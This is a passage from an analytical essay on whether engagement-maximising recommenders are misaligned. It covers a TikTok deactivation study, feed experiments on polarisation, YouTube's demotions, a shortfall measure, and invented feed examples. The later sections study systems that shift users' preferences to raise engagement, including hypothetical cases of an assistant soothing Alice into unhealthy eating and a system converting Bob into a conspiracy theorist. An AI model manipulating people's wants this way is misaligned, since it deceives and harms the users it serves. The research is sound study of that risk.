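The questions had real stakes. For the first one, a computer set a payment, and a student selected for the study received it only if she had been willing to accept less. Asking for more than she would really accept could only lose her a deal she wanted. A college-wide deactivation depended on recruiting more than two-thirds of the college's students.

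Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average valuation changed sign between the first question and the third.

| Average valuation by users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To deactivate alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| To deactivate after the others were asked to as well | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| For everyone to deactivate | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
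| Share of users who would pay for everyone to deactivate | 60% | 46% |

Together, the averages for TikTok give a typical student's payoffs in dollars, relative to a college where nobody uses TikTok.

| | Others use TikTok | Others have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The student uses it | −24 | 39 |
| The student does not | −79 | 0 |

A student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, by $55 if the others use it and by $39 if they don't. But when all the students use it, each ends up at −$24, instead of the $0 they would get if none of them did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table simplifies the experiment, because it shows averages, which leaves out large differences between students, and because the second question didn't guarantee that everyone else would stop.

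Students without TikTok accounts disliked it even more. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* that the average payment to switch TikTok off rises from $24 to $43 when non-users are included. When they asked users why they kept using a platform they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

The trapped student may be fully informed and have perfect self-control. As long as the others use TikTok, she would still use it after careful reflection, so her feed may seem faultless whether we judge it by her stated choices about videos or by her reflective interests. She wants everyone's behaviour to change, which no setting in her own app can bring about.

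One reason for caution is that only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may differ from those who refused. Another is that students at one college are unusually likely to know each other. Some might also have wanted everyone to deactivate simply because they dislike technology companies or the sight of people staring at phones. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps and found that students placed a large positive value on them. This makes a general dislike of phones an unlikely explanation but doesn't exclude a dislike of social media in particular.

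The experiment also didn't vary the recommender, so it can't show how much of the trap comes from ranking and how much from friends being on the same app. Maximising watch time could deepen the trap, since minutes watched out of anxiety count the same as any others. A recommender might, for example, favour the video that a whole school will be discussing tomorrow. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that a company can increase demand by making life without its product worse. They think their results particularly support regulating design features that do this.

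### Feeds and political hostility

Critics most often accuse recommenders of harming political life, and Korinek and Balwit use polarisation as their example of a social cost in the story of Mark. The experimental evidence is mixed. Many of the experiments measure affective polarisation, or hostility towards people who support the other party.

The largest experiments detected no effect on polarisation. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content that people saw but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). A related experiment on Facebook reduced what people saw from sources that shared their politics, and it also found no effect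 on polarisation.

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content. In the summer of 2024, they recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X and saw at least some political posts there. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

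The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Comparison groups in each experiment kept their ordinary feeds. In all, 1,256 people finished the study and rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

- People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06.
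- People who saw more of them ended up 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79.
- In surveys inside the feed, the first group reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and the second about 5 points more. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

The changes in warmth that Piccardi and colleagues found are about 2 degrees out of 100, and both intervals come close to zero. They compare the changes to about three years of the long-run rise in partisan hostility in the United States, which makes them sound large. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. The experiment is good evidence that the political content of a feed can affect how people feel about their opponents, at least briefly.

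Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent on X, visits, reposts or likes, so an operator could apparently reduce this kind of hostility without losing much engagement. But maximising engagement would not favour either change, since neither increases it.

Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation, and published it in 2026. X let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and 24% of the 4,965 participants had been using the chronological feed. The researchers paid everyone to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, so they could measure the effect of switching the ranking on separately from the effect of switching it off.

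| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on (percentage points) | Effect of switching ranking off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

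All the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither change affected hostility to the other party, party identification or people's sense of well-being. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the shifts in opinion, of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, are small by convention but appeared after only seven weeks. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which might take much longer to shift than an experiment lasts.

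The difference between the two columns makes the 2020 results less reassuring. People who tried the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after the ranking was off. If feeds have lasting effects like this, switching one off reveals little about what it did when people first used it. But the people whose opinions shifted had previously used the chronological feed, unlike most users, so their response might not be typical. The direction of the shift also depended on X's ranking, which promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news organisations. Another company's ranking might do neither.

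Some people think a shift to the right harms society and others think it improves it, so Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering can't determine whether the shift counts against X. People on both sides might still agree that a company shouldn't move voters' opinions in either direction without telling them.

None of these experiments tested a video recommender that maximises watch time. They also compared groups within the same country, so they would miss any effect that reached both groups equally, however large it was. For example, if ranked feeds reward politicians for insulting each other, people with every kind of feed will encounter the insults, through television and conversation as well as the app. This is a reason not to treat the null results as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence of harm.

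### When YouTube overrules its viewers

An operator can act on a view of social welfare without waiting for this evidence. In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, less often. Its examples included phoney cures for serious illnesses and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change applied to less than 1% of the site's content, and the videos stayed available to anyone who looked for them.

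Human evaluators judge whether a video is inaccurate or deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and harmful or likely to cause harm. YouTube combines their answers into a score, trains a model to reproduce their judgements, and applies the model to every video. It said in 2021 that its responsibility to its community and to society can take priority over clicks, watch time, survey answers and likes. This goes further than correcting watch time with satisfaction surveys, because YouTube recommends fewer flat-earth videos even to viewers who give them five stars.

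YouTube reported that demoting borderline videos reduced American watch time on them by 70%, counting only watch time from recommendations of channels people didn't subscribe to. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On ‘Borderline’ Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%* (2019), the company had made more than 30 changes to achieve this reduction. By March 2021, YouTube had extended the demotion to every market where it operated.

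The figure comes from YouTube and depends on the company's own judgement of which videos are borderline. It also doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed, or whether determined viewers found the same videos through search. Even so, a fall of that size suggests that an operator can stop most borderline viewing that comes from recommending channels people don't subscribe to.

YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average than others, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views. But a personalised recommender chooses videos for each viewer separately. If a small group would watch flat-earth videos for hours, a watch-time maximiser will show those videos to that group and different ones to everyone else, so the benchmarks conflict over what that group is shown.

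Demoting tabloid-style videos eventually raised watch time by 0.5%, so in that case YouTube's commercial interest agreed with societal welfare. YouTube also had a commercial reason to demote borderline videos, since many advertisers refused to appear beside them and each view was a lost chance to earn money. These demotions are therefore weak evidence of altruism.

### Who chooses, and how to add people up

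Saying that a recommender should serve society doesn't settle who decides what society wants. Korinek and Balwit consider a perfectly altruistic operator who tries to carry out society's preferences. If the operator misreads those preferences, or they change, he becomes a dictator. Korinek and Balwit think this risk is significant wherever no democratic process can correct the mistake, and viewers can't vote out YouTube's management. They also expect agreement to shrink as groups grow. That is a problem for a company that applies one policy worldwide, because a rating guideline that suits one country may offend another.

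Even a well-meaning public body would have to decide how to combine gains and losses. Adding up welfare avoids Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings alone, but it requires a way to compare one person's pleasure with another's distress. The usual measure is money, which gives more weight to people who have more of it. The Instagram results show how much the method matters. On average, users would pay $6 for everyone to deactivate, so the sum of their valuations counts against Instagram. But only 46% would pay anything, so users would probably vote to keep Instagram.

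A defender of the benchmark can answer that people who disagree about Instagram can still agree about fake cancer cures. A partial ordering is attractive for this reason, and I think this is the best reply available. But if a recommender is misaligned with society only where nearly everyone agrees, the benchmark will exclude many of the complaints that people feel most strongly about, including most political ones. Korinek and Balwit accept this and leave the unresolved conflicts to governance.

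### Power over speech

The word "harmful" can cover almost anything an official or an executive dislikes. A government with the power to order platforms to promote social welfare could treat criticism of itself as a threat to public trust, and a platform with the power to decide alone could do the same with criticism of its owner. YouTube's test for borderline videos includes "insensitive or intolerant" as well as "inaccurate", and people disagree far more about what is insensitive or intolerant than about what is inaccurate. YouTube itself cites the frequent lack of consensus about misinformation as a reason to demote it instead of removing it.

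Leaving the ranking alone wouldn't remove this power, because somebody has to choose an order for the videos. In the experiment on X, a feed that nobody had presented as a political programme had political effects. Still, a watch-time rule may damage public debate by accident, whereas a rule against harmful opinions gives somebody the authority to steer it deliberately.

Judging a recommender by its effects on society doesn't require giving anyone the authority to rule on particular opinions. Several of the proposed remedies involve no such rulings.

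- Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments modelled on those for roads and pipelines, and the EU's Digital Services Act already requires its largest platforms to assess risks to society.
- They also discuss taxes, which suit activities that cause some harm at high volume but don't deserve a ban. A tax on advertising beyond a certain number of minutes per user would be one example.
- Bursztyn and colleagues list voluntary schemes that would help people leave a platform together, which would release those in a trap without restricting what anybody may say.

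Reranking political posts is harder to defend on these grounds, because a model has to classify the posts by what they express. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between its effects on Democrats and on Republicans. This is reassuring about how reranking affects readers, but it doesn't show that the model demoted both parties' posts equally often, or that it should have.

### How far society's complaint holds

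A watch-time maximiser gives no weight to people outside the app unless harming them reduces viewing. The fault by this benchmark is in the objective, as it was for stated choice. The recommender will increase watch time even when doing so causes a harm to others that nearly everyone would refuse to accept. Videos that talk sick people out of treatment are the clearest example, even if every viewer is content.

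The evidence that such a recommender damages democracy is much weaker. Experiments on platforms with other objectives give evidence of small effects on opinions and hostility, though it is unclear how long the effects on hostility last, and large studies have found no effect. These findings justify attention to the risk, but they do not measure the damage done by maximising watch time. There is better evidence, at least among students, that people are harmed by the trap of using an app to avoid being left out, but changing the recommender's objective might not free them from it. If TikTok switched to a recommender that maximised satisfaction, a student whose friends all stayed on the app would still have to choose between joining them and being left out.

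## One recommender judged by all four benchmarks

The same recommender could draw complaints from a company that wants loyal customers, a viewer who wishes she had slept and a student who feels obliged to join in. How justified each complaint is depends on what else the recommender could have shown.

### Misalignment as a shortfall

One way to measure how far a recommender misses a benchmark is to ask how much better it could have done by that benchmark. The answer is a shortfall:

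$$S_b(f)=\max_{g\in F}V_b(g)-V_b(f)$$

- $f$ is the feed that the recommender delivers.
- $F$ is the set of feasible feeds, meaning those it could have delivered with the videos and data it had.
- $V_b(g)$ is the value of feed $g$ by benchmark $b$.
- $S_b(f)$ is the value that the delivered feed loses compared with the best feasible one.

A recommender is misaligned by a benchmark if this number is above zero, and a larger number means a worse misalignment.

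Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a similar definition in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They call a system misaligned if it maximises the reward it was given but scores poorly on the true reward, and severely misaligned if its true reward is as low as possible. In their example, a system starts in a waiting state worth 0, must pass through an unpleasant step worth −1, and then reaches a goal. If the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1 in 15 chance of success, the best policy repeats this cycle and earns about 1.1 per move on average. If the designer mistakenly credits the unpleasant step with 2 points because it leads to the goal, the system will stay at that step permanently. Its true reward is then −1 per move, the lowest possible, which is about 2.1 below the best policy's. A company that wants loyal viewers but rewards minutes watched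 takes a similar risk, because watching is only a step towards loyalty.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model, a user may lose a little on every video, so her shortfall can grow in proportion to how long she watches.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) proposes measuring how far the goals of several parties conflict in a particular area, whereas a shortfall measures the value lost by one feed. In its shopping example, the retailer, the customer and the recommender are much better aligned on groceries than on household goods, where impulse buying brings their goals into conflict. One overall figure can likewise hide large differences between kinds of content.

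### An invented evening

Suppose a viewer opens a video app and the recommender could build any of four feeds for her. The numbers in this example are invented.

- Feed A is a chain of cliffhangers. It keeps her up late, and she drives to work tired.
- Feed B is a series of pranks. She loves them and tries them out on strangers.
- Feed C is a documentary she has been meaning to see.
- Feed D mixes comedy with a first-aid course.

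Reflective value is what the evening is worth to her when she thinks it over, compared with what she would have done without the app. Societal welfare is the sum of reflective value, the effect on other people and the operator's profit, all measured in points. The operator makes 0.1 points of profit per minute watched.

| Feed | Minutes watched | Average stars | Reflective value | Effect on others | Operator's profit | Societal welfare |
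|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 3.4 | 10 | −15 | 12 | 7 |
| B | 90 | 4.6 | 25 | −20 | 9 | 14 |
| C | 45 | 4.2 | 40 | 0 | 4.5 | 44.5 |
| D | 60 | 3.9 | 30 | +15 | 6 | 51 |

A recommender that maximises the evening's watch time shows feed A. The viewer would rate B highest but would choose C on reflection, and D is best for society. Each feed's shortfall is the best value in the column minus that feed's value. The first column assumes the operator wants only watch time.

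| Feed | Operator intent (minutes) | Stated choice (stars) | Reflective interest (points) | Societal welfare (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.2 | 30 | 44 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 15 | 37 |
| C | 75 | 0.4 | 0 | 6.5 |
| D | 60 | 0.7 | 10 | 0 |

Every feed is best by one benchmark and falls short by the other three, so a recommender that showed C or D would also be misaligned by somebody's standard. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) describes a related conflict in some systems with many users, where recommendations that suit each user unavoidably trade off against the welfare of the whole system. The size of each shortfall therefore matters more than whether it is zero. C and D come close to the best feed for society, while A and B fall far short of it.

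Feed B also shows that fixing a recommender by one benchmark can leave it poor by another. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues offers a real parallel. The timeline they built from users' stated choices was less angry than Twitter's own, but they found no significant difference in how the two affected readers' views of their political allies and opponents.

Which feed is best for society depends on how much weight the sum gives to different people. If a point for others counts for less than about 57% of a point for the viewer or the operator, feed C scores higher than feed D. C scores higher than feed A at any weight, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree to reject A.

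### A month of evenings

So far the example has covered only one evening. Suppose that how often the viewer comes back depends on what she is shown, and that an evening without the app counts as zero for everyone.

| Feed | Evenings a month | Minutes | Reflective value | Effect on others | Societal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,200 | 100 | −150 | 70 |
| B | 16 | 1,440 | 400 | −320 | 224 |
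| C | 20 | 900 | 800 | 0 | 890 |
| D | 18 | 1,080 | 540 | +270 | 918 |

If the operator wanted lasting viewing, feed A fails by the operator's standard too, by 240 minutes a month. The software and logs are the same as before, but the verdict is different because the operator counts minutes over a different period.

The ideal watch-time maximiser would therefore show B, and only a cruder system that maximises each evening's watch time separately would show A. Switching from A to B removes the shortfalls in minutes and stars and quadruples the viewer's reflective value, but that is still only half of what C would give her. Strangers do worse under B because she watches pranks on 16 evenings instead of cliffhangers on 10. In this example, maximising watch time over a longer period helps the operator and the viewer but leaves people who never use the app worse off.

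The operator may be able to help its users much more while giving up very little. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items on each visit, and the user picks one or leaves. Most users prefer popular items, but a few get enormous value from a niche. If those few are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by showing only popular items, even if it takes future visits into account, so it never finds out who would have loved the niche.

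Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that first shows one item of each kind, then drops the niche item if the user's choices suggest she doesn't care for it. Engagement falls only slightly because a popular item is always available.

| Weight of each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in users' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
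| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform in this model would give up almost no engagement by making the trade, yet the engagement maximiser still doesn't make it. The size of the gain to users depends on the strong assumption that the rarer a niche's fans are, the more each of them values it. If fans make up 1% of users, a niche item is worth 99 units to each of them, while a popular one is worth 1. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with other distributions of value, and in many of them the engagement maximiser again gained very little engagement while leaving users much worse off. But nobody has measured how many real viewers are missing a niche they would love, or how much they would value it.

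### Better than random

Someone who builds recommenders might object that this is unfair, because people would surely rather have YouTube's recommendations than random videos, so the recommender is already aligned with them in a basic sense. Suppose a random feed in the invented example keeps the viewer watching for 20 minutes, earns 2.5 stars, has a reflective value of 2 and has no effect on others.

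| Feed | Minutes watched | Average stars | Reflective value | Societal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 3.4 | 10 | 7 |
| Random | 20 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |

Feed A is better than a random feed by all four benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the earlier verdict, because A is still much worse than the best feasible feed.

One practical advantage of using a random feed as a comparison is that any company can build one tomorrow. Nobody knows what the best feasible feed would be, so nobody can measure exactly how far a recommender falls short of it. But if a company tests another feed and gets better results by the chosen benchmark, its current recommender falls short by at least that difference.

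Estimates of the full gap rely on guesswork. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon define better alignment mainly by users' reflective interests. They estimate that people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or about 100 million years every year. They then guess, without measurements to support it, that aligned recommenders would improve well-being during that time by 1%, which would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. They say the total could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller.

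### How the comparison changes the result

Netflix has published unusually good figures on simpler alternatives to its own recommender. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to data on two million American users and about 7,000 titles. Its predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a five-week experiment with about a million users in each group. They used the model to estimate how often people would watch something if Netflix replaced its recommender.

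| Replacement | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Matrix factorisation, an older way of predicting tastes from viewing patterns | −4% |

The same recommender seems four times as valuable when compared with random titles as when compared with the older method. Even the 16% may seem small because users in the model could still search for titles and continue series they had started. Zielnicki and colleagues think actual losses would probably be larger, because people would lose trust in worse recommendations. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it. They decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit, so these figures concern engagement only.

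Random recommendations might also look better if creators had time to respond to them. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations by improving their videos or by adding tricks such as clickbait, which take less effort. Under engagement-based ranking, creators add tricks until users are barely willing to watch. Under random recommendations, tricks win no extra audience, so creators make plain videos with no tricks and little effort. If all users tolerate tricks equally and a plain video is worth watching, users are better off with random recommendations. If there are two groups of users with different tolerance for tricks, either system can be better for users.

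This result is less damaging to real recommenders than it sounds, because the model's random system picks only from videos the user would willingly watch. A random draw from everything on YouTube would be much worse. But the model does reveal a weakness in the platforms' own evidence. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the long-running comparisons with chronological feeds measured effects only on the viewers who received them. They can't show what creators would make if everyone's feed changed.

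A recommender can also be slightly better than none and far worse than an alternative recommender. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) simulated a network of people who either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them. People ask for a new neighbour only when the present one cheats, so a recommender that introduces more cheats gets more requests, which count as engagement. In networks of 1,000 people, about 6% ended up cooperating under the engagement-seeking recommender, compared with none when people found new neighbours locally without a recommender and 52% under a recommender that introduced cooperators. The figures are only illustrative, because Carvalho couldn't train a real engagement maximiser on so large a network and used random introductions instead.

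### Choosing a comparison feed

Judging harm in medicine involves a similar choice. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define harm as how much worse off a person is than they would have been under a default action, so someone has to choose the default. They suggest a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent doctor. A doctor whose patients do better than they would have on a placebo may still be negligent if those patients do worse than they would have under standard practice.

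The right comparison for a recommender depends on the decision being made. A parent deciding whether to delete an app should compare an evening with the app to an evening without it. An engineer testing whether personalisation works can compare personalised recommendations with popular or random videos. A regulator investigating carelessness might compare the recommender's results with what similar companies achieve. Anyone who wants to know how much better the recommender could be has to look for the best feasible feed and compare it with that.

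Comparing totals can also hide who loses. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are the same, but only the second treatment kills people who would have lived without it. In the invented example, total welfare is 3 points higher with feed A than with the random feed, because the viewer gains 8 and the operator gains 10 while other people lose 15.

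The comparison also matters when someone expresses shortfalls as percentages. A shortfall of 1.2 stars cannot be compared directly with one of 30 points, and doubling a scale would double the shortfall without changing anything for the viewer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes a measure that avoids these problems, the proportion of attainable value lost. For a feed, this is the shortfall divided by the difference in value between the best and worst feasible feeds.

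| Benchmark | A's loss, with four feasible feeds | A's loss, with the random feed added |
|---|---|---|
| Operator intent (minutes in one evening) | 0% | 0% |
| Stated choice | 100% | 57% |
| Reflective interest | 100% | 79% |
| Societal welfare | 100% | 94% |

With only the original feeds available, A is the worst choice by three benchmarks, which Marklund and colleagues would call severe misalignment. Adding the random feed makes A look better, although A hasn't changed and nobody would want to show the random feed. Percentages solve the problem of units, but a company could improve its score by including a terrible feed in the comparison. The shortfall in stars or points avoids this problem because it compares A only with the best feed.

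### Verdicts and remedies

Calling a recommender misaligned therefore requires a benchmark and a comparison feed. Two people who agree on all the facts about feed A can still reach opposite verdicts if one compares its watch time with a random feed's and the other compares its effect on society with feed D's. The table uses the best feasible feed as the comparison throughout and matches each fault with a remedy.

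| Benchmark | Verdict on feed A | Where the fault lies | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator intent, if the operator wants minutes this evening | Aligned (shortfall 0) | Nowhere in the software; any complaint is about the operator's goal | Change the operator's incentives or the rules it works under |
| Operator intent, if the operator wants lasting viewing | Misaligned (240 minutes a month) | The system counts each evening separately | Count return visits and run longer experiments |
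| Stated choice | Misaligned (1.2 stars) | The objective gives no weight to what users say | Add survey answers to the objective and provide controls that work |
| Reflective interest | Misaligned (30 points) | The objective counts unwanted viewing as a success | Let users set limits and goals in advance, and measure regret |
| Societal welfare | Misaligned (44 points) | The objective leaves out people who don't use the app | Assess effects on others, and tax or regulate the harmful ones |

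## When the recommender changes what users want

If a recommender shapes what users want, their ratings, button presses and next-day regrets can't show whether it gives them what they want. Suppose a month of recommendations gives a viewer a taste for angry political videos. She will now rate those videos highly because of the system her ratings are supposed to help evaluate. Careful reflection may not correct this, since she would be reflecting with her new taste. Unlike someone whose impulses conflict with her considered judgment on the same evening, this viewer may wholeheartedly want one thing in March and another in April.

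### From cooking to outrage

At first the viewer values an hour of cooking videos at 5 points and an hour of outrage videos at 3. A month later, after the recommender has shown her mostly outrage videos, she values cooking at 2 and outrage at 6.

| | Hour of cooking | Hour of outrage | Outrage compared with cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tastes | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Later tastes | 2 | 6 | +4 |

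Serving outrage is 2 points worse by her earlier tastes and 4 points better by her later ones. No amount of data on her viewing can settle which comparison is right.

The change can also benefit the operator. Suppose she watches more of what she values more, so the points also measure how much she watches. Suppose too that her tastes would have stayed the same if the recommender had recommended only cooking videos. Outrage then scores 3 points in the first month and 6 in each later month, while cooking scores 5 every month.

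| Months that the recommender plans for | Total from cooking | Total from outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | 21 |
| 12 | 60 | 69 |

A recommender that maximises viewing over one or two months shows her cooking videos. One that plans for four months or more shows her outrage videos, because the extra viewing later makes up for the loss in the first month.

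### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought this argument to a wide audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that the systems social media companies use to maximise clicks get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict than by just showing them what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so such a system will tend to make users more extreme. To do this, it needs only feedback on which sequences of items lead to more clicks, not an understanding of politics or psychology.

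If changed users produce more of what the system maximises, and the system gives enough weight to the future, it follows logically that changing them is the better policy. Whether real systems meet these conditions is an empirical question. Feeds have to be able to change tastes, the new tastes have to produce more of what the system maximises than the old ones did, and the system has to plan far enough ahead. In the example, showing outrage is better in the long run only because the viewer comes to value it at 6, compared with 5 for cooking. If she had come to value outrage at 4, showing her cooking would have been better over any period.

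Few real systems may plan this far ahead. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), writing from Google, state in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that most practical recommenders of any importance optimise myopically, choosing each recommendation for its immediate result. A myopic system has no incentive to change next month's tastes because it doesn't count next month's viewing, but it can still shift tastes by accident. If a striking title leads a viewer to a few angry videos and she starts to enjoy them, the system will rank such videos higher and show her more of them. An ideal watch-time maximiser counts all future minutes, so it has the full incentive that Russell describes.

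### Moving simulated users

Russell helped to test the idea in a simulation, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The simulation represented each user's taste and each video as a direction on a circle, and a video was worth more to a user the closer its direction was to hers. Users all started with similar tastes and made ten choices from the selections a recommender offered. After each choice, a user's taste could move towards one that she expected the coming videos to satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could benefit from moving users' tastes into those regions.

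They compared recommenders by the total value of the videos users picked, judged by three sets of tastes. The third set is the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes formed with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
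| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users' tastes into the same region. Judged by users' initial tastes, the videos it recommended had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. With random recommendations, tastes drifted towards the opposite region.

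The penalised version earned credit for videos that users would also have valued with their initial tastes or with the tastes from random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues describe its loss of engagement as slight, but its engagement was 30% lower (5.28 against 7.49), and few operators would call that slight. More encouragingly, they could predict shifts in taste from records of what users had seen and picked, which every platform keeps. A penalised recommender trained only on simulated users built from such records scored 15.52 on the three measures combined, compared with 16.05 for one trained on the simulation's "real" users.

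The simulation shows that the incentive can work as Russell describes, but it doesn't show that this happens on YouTube. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. They also had to assume they knew how tastes lead to choices. They say nobody has yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

### Which wants should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the possible answers formally. They add to the usual model of reinforcement learning a term for the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The total value of what the system does over $H$ steps, if each step counts by the person's wants at the time, is

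$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

- $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind at step $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $R_{\theta_t}$ is the value that a person in this state of mind gives to what happens.
- $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the system does, and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation that follows.

If we replace $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$ throughout, we judge everything by the person's initial wants, and if we replace it with $\theta_H$, we judge everything by her final ones. Suppose that without any recommender, the viewer would have valued cooking at 4 and outrage at 3 from the second month on. Six months of each feed then compare as follows.

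| Wants that count | Six months of cooking | Six months of outrage | Better feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | 18 | Cooking |
| Current, month by month | 30 | 33 | Outrage |
| Final, under each feed | 30 | 36 | Outrage |
| Those she would have formed without the system | 25 | 18 | Cooking |
| Those formed by a process she accepts | 30 | 18 if she rejects the process, 33 if she accepts it | Depends on her |

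Judging each video by the user's current wants seems natural, because the person watching is the one who enjoys it or doesn't. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning already come close to this, since each click or minute they record reflects the user's tastes at that moment. Their paper proves a general version of Russell's claim for cases with two possible sets of wants and no way back from the second. If the long-run average value is higher after the change than it could be without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period changes the user's wants. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values the first step at −100 but, once converted, values each further step at +100, so the total is positive from the third step onwards.

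Judging a system by what a person wants at the end gives it even more freedom, because the person's initial objections no longer count. In another of their examples, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction would do better to soothe her worries about her health, so that she ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

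Judging the system by users' initial wants avoids this but can trap people. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will draw him back if he starts to recover. Asking him again every year doesn't help if the system has kept his views the same. Serving a person's initial wants can also lead to a life they dislike. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial wants would still make him a poet and keep him in that life.

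A recommender can be judged by the wants a person would have formed without it. This standard allows for ordinary growth, but nobody can observe those wants, and the wants people form under random recommendations are a crude substitute. The standard also doesn't count any improvement in a person's tastes that the recommender causes. If a viewer would never have discovered opera on her own, a recommender that taught her to love it did nothing for her by this standard.

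Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. A system may influence people only if its policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants they could come to have. They concede that this will often rule out everything except doing nothing. In the cooking example, though, the rule is too permissive. If doing nothing is worth 0 to the viewer, six months of outrage passes because it is worth 18 by her earlier tastes and 36 by her later ones. Cooking passes too. Outrage fails only if doing nothing means leaving her with a feed of cooking channels that she chose herself. The result therefore depends on what counts as doing nothing, just as any measure of shortfall depends on what the outcome is compared with.

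### Adaptive preferences

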